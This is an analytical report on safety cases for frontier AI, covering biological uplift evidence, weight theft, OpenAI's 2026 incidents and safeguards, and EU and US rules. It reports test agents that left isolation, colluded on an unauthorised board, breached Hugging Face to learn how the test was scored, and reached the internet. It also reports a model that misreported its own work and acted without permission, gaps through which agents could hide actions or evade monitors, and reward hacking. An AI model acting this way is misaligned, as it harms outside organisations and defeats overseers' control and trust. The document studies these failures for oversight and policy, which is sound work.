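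Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference could be chance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimate that the models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The fivefold increase in the invented example lies outside both ranges and is probably too high for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these.

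Models often gave the participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not easily recognise these errors. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models had outscored experts on written biology tests, so a developer should not use such tests alone to estimate how much a model would help a beginner in the lab.

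The trial is weak evidence about experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In its tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people got more from the model the more they already knew. So a model could help experts a lot while barely helping novices. This finding also weakens the second claim in the example safety case, that a model could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices. A developer could not make that claim about Mythos 5 without explaining why the help it gives to experts doesn't count.

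The trial also does not show how much risk later models pose. GPT-5 became available only partway through, and the models of 2026 are more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of this, and a model might help with it too. Repeating the trial with current models and a larger group would be worth the cost, especially if the group included people with some training.

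### Released and stolen weights

Nearly all the safeguards described so far depend on users reaching the model through the developer's own systems. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately. The developer can then no longer check requests, ban accounts, fix a bypass or withdraw the model. In the invented example, the expected number of successes would return to 0.50 a year and stay there. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues does not cover models with published weights.

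Protections inside a model are less reliable once others can alter it. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used a small amount of extra training to reverse techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving harmful topics out of the original training data seems more robust. But a developer that relies on missing knowledge is again making an inability argument, which is harder to make here because it has to cover every modification and tool that people might add later. The developer also can't set an expiry date and replace the model with a safer one, because the copies will remain in use.

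In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that gap persists, safeguards on a closed model delay wide access to its abilities by less than a year. The delay still helps if others use it to prepare.

The usual way of calculating added risk can then mislead. Suppose someone releases an open model as capable as the closed one in the example. Attackers would succeed 0.5% of the time even without the closed model, so the closed model would add no risk, with or without safeguards. Its developer could truthfully report this, although the expected number of successes had risen from 0.14 to 0.50. A developer that publishes its safety case should therefore report the total risk as well as its own share.

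Theft has the same effect for whoever obtains the weights. In 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave its systems, so copying the weights, which are very large, would take long enough to give the company time to notice. These controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Stronger attackers fall outside what the protection must withstand, as they do under the design basis threat for a nuclear plant.

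For CB-2, that limit excludes some of the most important attackers. The threshold concerns well-resourced teams, and states are best able to fund such a team and steal a model for it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting the abilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards. It did not think such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. Both judgements are about other people's intentions, which can change without any change in the model.

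The example safety case is weak on the same point. Clymer and colleagues support the claim that the safeguards will stay in place by citing the developer's commitments and stating that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That may be adequate for a case about novices, provided that nobody who steals the weights publishes them, but it would not be adequate for a case about states.

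Once a model's weights are public, the only remaining safeguards are those that do not depend on the model. Clymer and colleagues mention measures that reduce the harm from a successful attack or make every attempt less likely to succeed, whether or not it uses AI. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. If such measures halved everyone's chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks in the invented example would fall from 0.50 to 0.25 a year, even with the weights public. An AI developer can support these measures but does not control them, so it would need evidence from the organisations that do.

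## OpenAI's training safeguards after the Hugging Face incident

The safeguards against biological misuse mostly limit what users can get from a released model, but a model can also do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, and the company now writes safety cases for training runs as well as reviewing models before release.

### The July incident

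Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then took steps to contain them.

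METR, which also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, published a separate investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

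OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report by Singh. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests.

### A neglected scenario and a safeguard taken on trust

OpenAI gave too little weight to the possibility that agents under test would attack an outside company. It also made the separate mistake of relying on isolation that failed.

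The company's rules probably contributed to the first mistake. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before a model with "High" capability is deployed, but only "Critical" models also need them during development. The framework tracks a hazard fully only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which cover areas that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet those criteria. It had therefore identified hazards much like the one that occurred in July, but had postponed dealing with them partly because nobody could measure them well.

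In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that older safety frameworks across the industry had focused on deploying finished models rather than on developing them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

The second mistake made the first more dangerous. An assessor who sees little reason to worry about what agents might do outside their test environment, because they cannot leave it, has excluded that scenario only by relying on the isolation. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on high-risk internal deployments and frontier training, but the July agents were in an evaluation. The company learned what its agents had done four days after the victim announced the attack.

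### The pauses

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security controls. The company had found that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and it acted before it was certain. The Critical level was the only part of the old framework that applied during development.

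On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company told reporters that the changes were not only a response to the breach, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

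In September, a model in training used a misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Singh dates this to 2 September, but IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of a later OpenAI post, gives 20 September and a halt of 11 days. The later date fits both reports of the aftermath, since OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after 20 September. The Press Trust of India also gave 20 September at the time, so 2 September is probably an error.

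OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said this case was separate from that of the models whose training it had paused, and it hopes to train new versions from the same base model.

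The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a product because of such results. But comparing a model with its predecessor is a relative standard. A model that deceived users as often as GPT-6 Astra would have shown no regression, even if that rate was unacceptable.

### The September guidelines

In its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

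That admission is fair, and training makes the difficulty worse because the developer has to argue about a model that does not exist yet. Requiring documents before a run continues, as well as before it starts, at least lets the developer update the argument as the model changes.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI has other documents, such as its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the later use of models inside or outside the company. The main technical parts of the guidelines are alignment training, containment and monitoring. The table draws on thezvi and on The Indian Express's report on the guidelines.

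| Part | What it must achieve | Evidence proposed | No figure reported for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model does not learn to cheat or take unauthorised actions | Reviews of training data by people and AI agents; alignment tests, including worst-case stress tests; checks on whether the model recognises tests | The results that should block a run |
| Containment | The model cannot leave its test environment | Repeated attacks on that environment, and on every service the model could touch, by partly trained versions of frontier models | How many failed attacks are enough |
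| Monitoring | Staff learn of misaligned actions in time to prevent harm | A live monitor that misses few such actions; alerts that reach a person on call and can pause the run | The share of actions it may miss, and the tolerable rate of false alarms |

The main worry in alignment training is reward hacking, when a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. A model that gains by cheating in training may learn to cheat elsewhere, so OpenAI wants developers to remove tasks that reward cheating and adjust the graders to penalise it. The automatic graders should not have access to the model's written reasoning. If they penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent explanations without changing its behaviour, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

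OpenAI also wants developers to set thresholds that block a run if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. These thresholds address a weakness in the Gemini safety case, where a model could have behaved differently because it noticed the test. The guidelines call for a pass mark in only a few places, including this one, although each developer apparently has to set its own.

The proposed attacks would give direct evidence that containment works, which OpenAI lacked in July. But the number of attacks needed depends on how many agents will run. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 1% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,200 agents making one attempt each would produce about 12 escapes. Developers would also have to repeat the attacks during the training run, because the partly trained models that carry them out will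 be weaker than the finished model if it keeps improving.

Under the monitoring guidelines, the affected run should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This default is useful because nobody has to give permission to stop. On Piper Alpha, the neighbouring platforms kept pumping because their crews waited for that permission. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to grade other models, so that they can undo its effects.

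OpenAI also proposes that staff write down dissenting views before a run, that developers keep agents' records in storage nobody can alter, and that developers investigate and disclose incidents. thezvi considers the full list far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that listing risks one by one can leave out risks nobody thought of. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model's behaviour, and attempts are likely to be much more common than successful breaches.

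### How well the monitoring works

OpenAI has published more about its monitoring than about its other safeguards. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automatic investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

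These time limits resemble the performance standard for an offshore refuge because someone can check whether OpenAI meets them. But they measure only speed, so meeting them doesn't show how many dangerous actions the monitor catches.

OpenAI tested detection by replaying the recorded July activity with the new system in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

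The replay is good evidence that the system would have given OpenAI time to stop that attack, but weaker evidence about future attacks, because the engineers knew about the July incident when they expanded the system and agents in a recording cannot react to a monitor. The September result is more convincing because it involved something new. Even if both were fair tests, two detections out of two would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches more than about 22% of such incidents. OpenAI may also not know about incidents that the monitor missed.

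The September model still reached a public chatbot, so the monitor limited the breach but did not prevent it. OpenAI's new "Control Room" system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of staff giving the order, according to IT之家. Nearly all the delay is therefore in noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A response within an hour would have been quick enough in July, but an agent that could do serious damage in ten minutes would finish before anyone had to respond.

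METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security limits and act with their users' full permissions (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. For internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic (CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*).

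Coverage matters as much as the quality of the monitor. A monitor that caught 95% of dangerous actions in the traffic it saw would catch 71% overall at the lower estimate of coverage and 89% at the upper one. These figures hold only if dangerous actions are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored traffic. An agent trying to avoid notice would prefer unmonitored traffic, like the attackers who choose a nuclear plant's weakest point.

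The reviewers assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July, so their findings do not show that the later version has the same faults. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in use, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes. They published their summary on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

### Layers of protection and reviews between stages

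OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), released in November, describes four layers of protection, meant to back each other up if one fails. The company writes that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely only on sandboxing, which isolates a model in a restricted environment. It also now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out.

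A model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another to move to external deployment. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, company messages and code. Isolation then protects less, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

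This order is sensible, but it means that safety depends more on alignment just as the model gets more access. GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a newer model can be worse aligned than the one before, and the outside reviewers found gaps in the controls on coding agents. The layers may also fail together, because the alignment tests and the monitors both rely partly on what the model writes in its reasoning. A model skilled at hiding its intentions could pass the tests and then evade the monitors. The September incident is more encouraging for the approach, because monitoring caught the failure of isolation.

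At each review, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That wording leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgment. OpenAI applied a similar test when it halted training in September. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

### The proposal for agreed thresholds

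On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards for all leading developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* contains two principles: there should be limits, which can change over time, on how far AI surpasses people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal followed a 22 November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

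The capability threshold would work as a screening rule, since a developer whose model stayed below it would not have to make the demonstration. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens, and the model gives each one a probability *p*ᵢ based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

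A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The measure takes little compute and changes smoothly as models improve, but it is difficult to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each giving it a total natural log probability of −200. If one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, the first model has a perplexity of about 7.4 and the second about 12.2. To share a threshold, companies would need to use the same text and measure its length the same way.

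According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious because reinforcement learning, the kind of training the September guidelines are about, can make a model far better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A threshold based mainly on perplexity might therefore miss the runs that most need a safety case, and the other evaluations would have to identify them.

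OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This choice follows from the incidents and from the company's observation that more capable models have become harder to monitor. The proposal does not specify the perplexity at which the first threshold would fall or the level of monitorability that a developer must demonstrate. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot". OpenAI also expects any standard to need some judgement, as nuclear safety cases do, although nuclear inspectors start from published numbers.

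OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, even though these figures are commercially sensitive. The figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### Who judges the safety case

Under the September guidelines, several senior managers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. This is stricter than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but perhaps also to classify fewer events as incidents.

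All these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board, whereas an offshore platform needs an independent verifier. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's closest equivalent, a set of agreements it signed with four outside organisations on 16 November. OpenAI says the first assessments will complement its safety cases.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case needs claims of this sort.

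METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed scope, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the alignment tests, with access to safety case documents. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

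The public will see only part of the results. In the summer review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo has better terms, under which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but may not remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the July incident involved an unreleased model.

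In September, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-like access. thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of this because they are brief pilots, limit whom the assessors can talk to, and do not cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the July incident and know how such access works in practice. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet standardised this kind of assessment, and that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

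As thezvi describes their work, none of the four would decide whether a run goes ahead. The November proposal does not settle this either, because OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it judged safety cases, it would be examining the companies that created it, and its value would depend on whether it could tell one of them to stop.

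## What European and American rules let AI developers leave out

The leading AI companies are still planning their own standards body, but governments already have rules about which risks a developer must assess. The European Union names four risks and requires developers to reduce them to an acceptable level. California and New York rely mainly on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, and Illinois's SB 315 adds audits.

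### The four risks named in the EU Code

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives developers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced the same month that it would not sign. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

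CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the Code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model enables an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to build;
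- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory can't leave any of these out at the start, however weak it believes its model is. It may still conclude that the model is too weak to cause serious harm, but only after analysing the risk, and it has to make this inability argument openly and support it with evidence.

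### How a developer identifies other risks

A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, starting from broad types of risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination and non-consensual intimate images. The signatory must consider past incidents, near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then works out where each risk would come from, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies, or the tools people connect to it.

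A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. A developer can exclude a serious harm that lacks even one of these characteristics. Suppose teenagers use a new model to make fake intimate images of their classmates. The harm is real and common, but if much older models produce equally convincing images, the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. This exclusion by definition leaves the victims to rely on other laws.

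The Code limits this freedom. Signatories agree to read the list of risks in good faith when in doubt, and they accept a precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. They must also record their key decisions and show these records to the AI Office on request. The office can therefore ask why a developer left something out, but the public has no such right. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a written justification for every exclusion without having to ask.

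### Scenarios, acceptance criteria and safety margins

For each identified risk, the developer writes scenarios in which it could lead to harm. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail. The developer must then test the model, both for known dangers and through an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. It also estimates the probability and severity of the harm, which can be a range of percentages and euros or just a label such as "moderate".

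The developer also has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and explains why the remaining risk would be acceptable. It also forecasts when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. This forecast is useful because an inability argument needs a date after which it should no longer be relied on.

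The Code requires the developer to leave a safety margin when it compares the model with the tiers, to allow for improvements after release and abilities that tests missed, but it doesn't specify the size of the margin. In an invented example, a model reaches a dangerous tier if it completes 50% of a set of weapons-related tasks, and it completes 35% in tests. Better prompts and tools have usually added 10 percentage points in the year after release, and earlier tests missed another 8 points. The developer should then treat the model as if it could complete 53%, which puts it in the dangerous tier. A developer that expected smaller improvements could keep the same model below that tier.

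The margin must also allow for people circumventing, deactivating or subverting safeguards. Deactivation is a realistic concern because Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for nearly a year.

### What the Code requires as proof of safeguards

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and reassess them, or restrict or withdraw the model. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which covers jailbreaks and attempts to remove a model's protections by further training.

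Before putting the model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, and the American and Japanese nuclear exclusions should have been subject to the same requirement to state when the argument would fail. But the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report, whereas an offshore operator must wait for the regulator to accept its safety case. The developer also chooses its own tiers and margins, so two developers could follow the Code and tolerate quite different levels of risk.

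The Code is more specific about model theft. Signatories must name the attackers their security should stop, including non-state groups and insiders, which can include AI models. The Code describes a non-state group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This works like the design basis threat for a nuclear plant, except that the Code publishes the size of the force. Developers must also add any other attackers they expect, but they don't have to include states otherwise.

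A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is generally reasonable, because a thief would gain little. However, a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, so the comparison should include the tasks that matter for each risk.

### Models that are "similarly safe"

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. A model broadly qualifies if its developer foresees no materially different scenario, finds that the model does no better on relevant benchmarks, and knows of no other difference that would increase the risk. The developer then does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also do not have to publish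 summaries for such models.

This saves effort when a developer releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. Google DeepMind used similar reasoning when it relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro for the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. But the comparison is only as good as the reference model. A model can qualify as a reference by going through the full assessment, but one that was already on the market when the Code appeared can qualify without it. The developer must know the older model well and have no other reason to doubt it. The case for that model's safety then rests largely on its record, as the Nimrod's did.

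### Foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the risks of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

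For example, suppose a provider sells a program that helps recruiters decide which applications to read first. A busy recruiter might reject everyone in the bottom half without reading their applications. The provider can easily predict this, so it has to assess the harm to good candidates, even if its instructions forbid the practice. It would probably not have to assess the risk that someone adapts the program to choose burglary victims. No numerical frequency separates the two cases, so the provider has to judge what people are likely to do.

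The Act also limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. A provider could therefore leave out a misuse it foresees if it finds that it can do nothing about it. Under ONR's approach to the worst nuclear accidents, by contrast, an operator cannot claim to have practically eliminated a large release that it cannot prevent.

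For the risks that remain, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. This requires evidence that safeguards work, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce the model's risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

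These powers are only useful if the AI Office can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute prints with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that the office had exceptional staff but too few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole AI Act team to 200. They also worried about the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. If the office had to check them all, it would have little time for the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe.

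### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

The law defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

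- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a lot:

- incidents that harm 50 people or fewer and cause no more than $1 billion in damage;
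- harm that builds up over many incidents, whatever the total;
- cyberattacks that a person supervises, however much the model helps;
- political manipulation, discrimination and other violations of rights;
- information that is available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind;
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

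The single-incident limit has the same weakness as a nuclear operator's cut-off for each separate fault. If criminals used a model in 200 attacks on hospitals and five patients died in each, 1,000 people would die, but no single incident would reach the threshold. If the criminals supervised the model, the attacks would fall outside the definition for a second reason. The EU Code does cover such help, because its definition of cyber offence explicitly includes making sophisticated attacks easier for malicious people.

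California's definition fits loss of control better. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without meaningful human oversight, so the definition covers that kind of conduct if it could foreseeably cause harm on the required scale. SB 53 also requires the framework to address models that a developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### What the state laws require as proof

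Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate and uses outside assessors. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

None of these rules requires a developer to prove to the state that its safeguards work. A developer could comply by setting a high threshold, promising modest protection and keeping that promise. California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is legally unclear what would count as one. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to test "as appropriate"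 is much harder to break than a promise to test every model monthly.

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act drops the prohibition and largely follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish a framework and obey it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

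The amended act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, where a shorter deadline applies only to imminent danger. New York will also have a dedicated office to oversee developers, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. These provisions help the state learn about failures and punish them, but a developer still doesn't have to show before release that its safeguards are good enough. The prohibition might have forced a developer to defend its safeguards in court, although a judge would have had little precedent for deciding what risk was unreasonable.

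Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, and how much they prove depends on what the auditor examines. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run every test it promised without forming an opinion on whether its safeguards would stop an attacker. An auditor who checks only compliance with a framework would also miss any hazards the framework leaves out. To give the kind of assurance an offshore verifier does, the auditor would have to test the safeguards and ask why some hazards are missing from the framework.

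### How well companies justify their exclusions

American state laws rely heavily on what companies write in their frameworks, so it matters whether companies explain there what they leave out. SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

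One criterion is whether a company has clearly justified and documented its exclusions. A company can meet it by covering all the main risks in the research literature and breaking loss of control into parts, such as deception and self-replication. Otherwise it needs a strong reason for each omission, based on scientific literature, threat analysis that it discloses, or named outside experts who explain their views. A company earns further credit if it lists risks it might monitor later and states precisely what would make it start.

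| Score for justified exclusions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

OpenAI documents its exclusions best in the group. Its Preparedness Framework sets conditions for fully tracking a risk and lists the risks it is still researching, so a critic can argue that one of these meets the conditions. OpenAI did not score higher because it doesn't explain which condition each excluded risk fails. Its exclusions still left a gap, which the Hugging Face attack exposed.

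Amazon's framework covers weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, but omits manipulation and other forms of loss of control without giving a reason.

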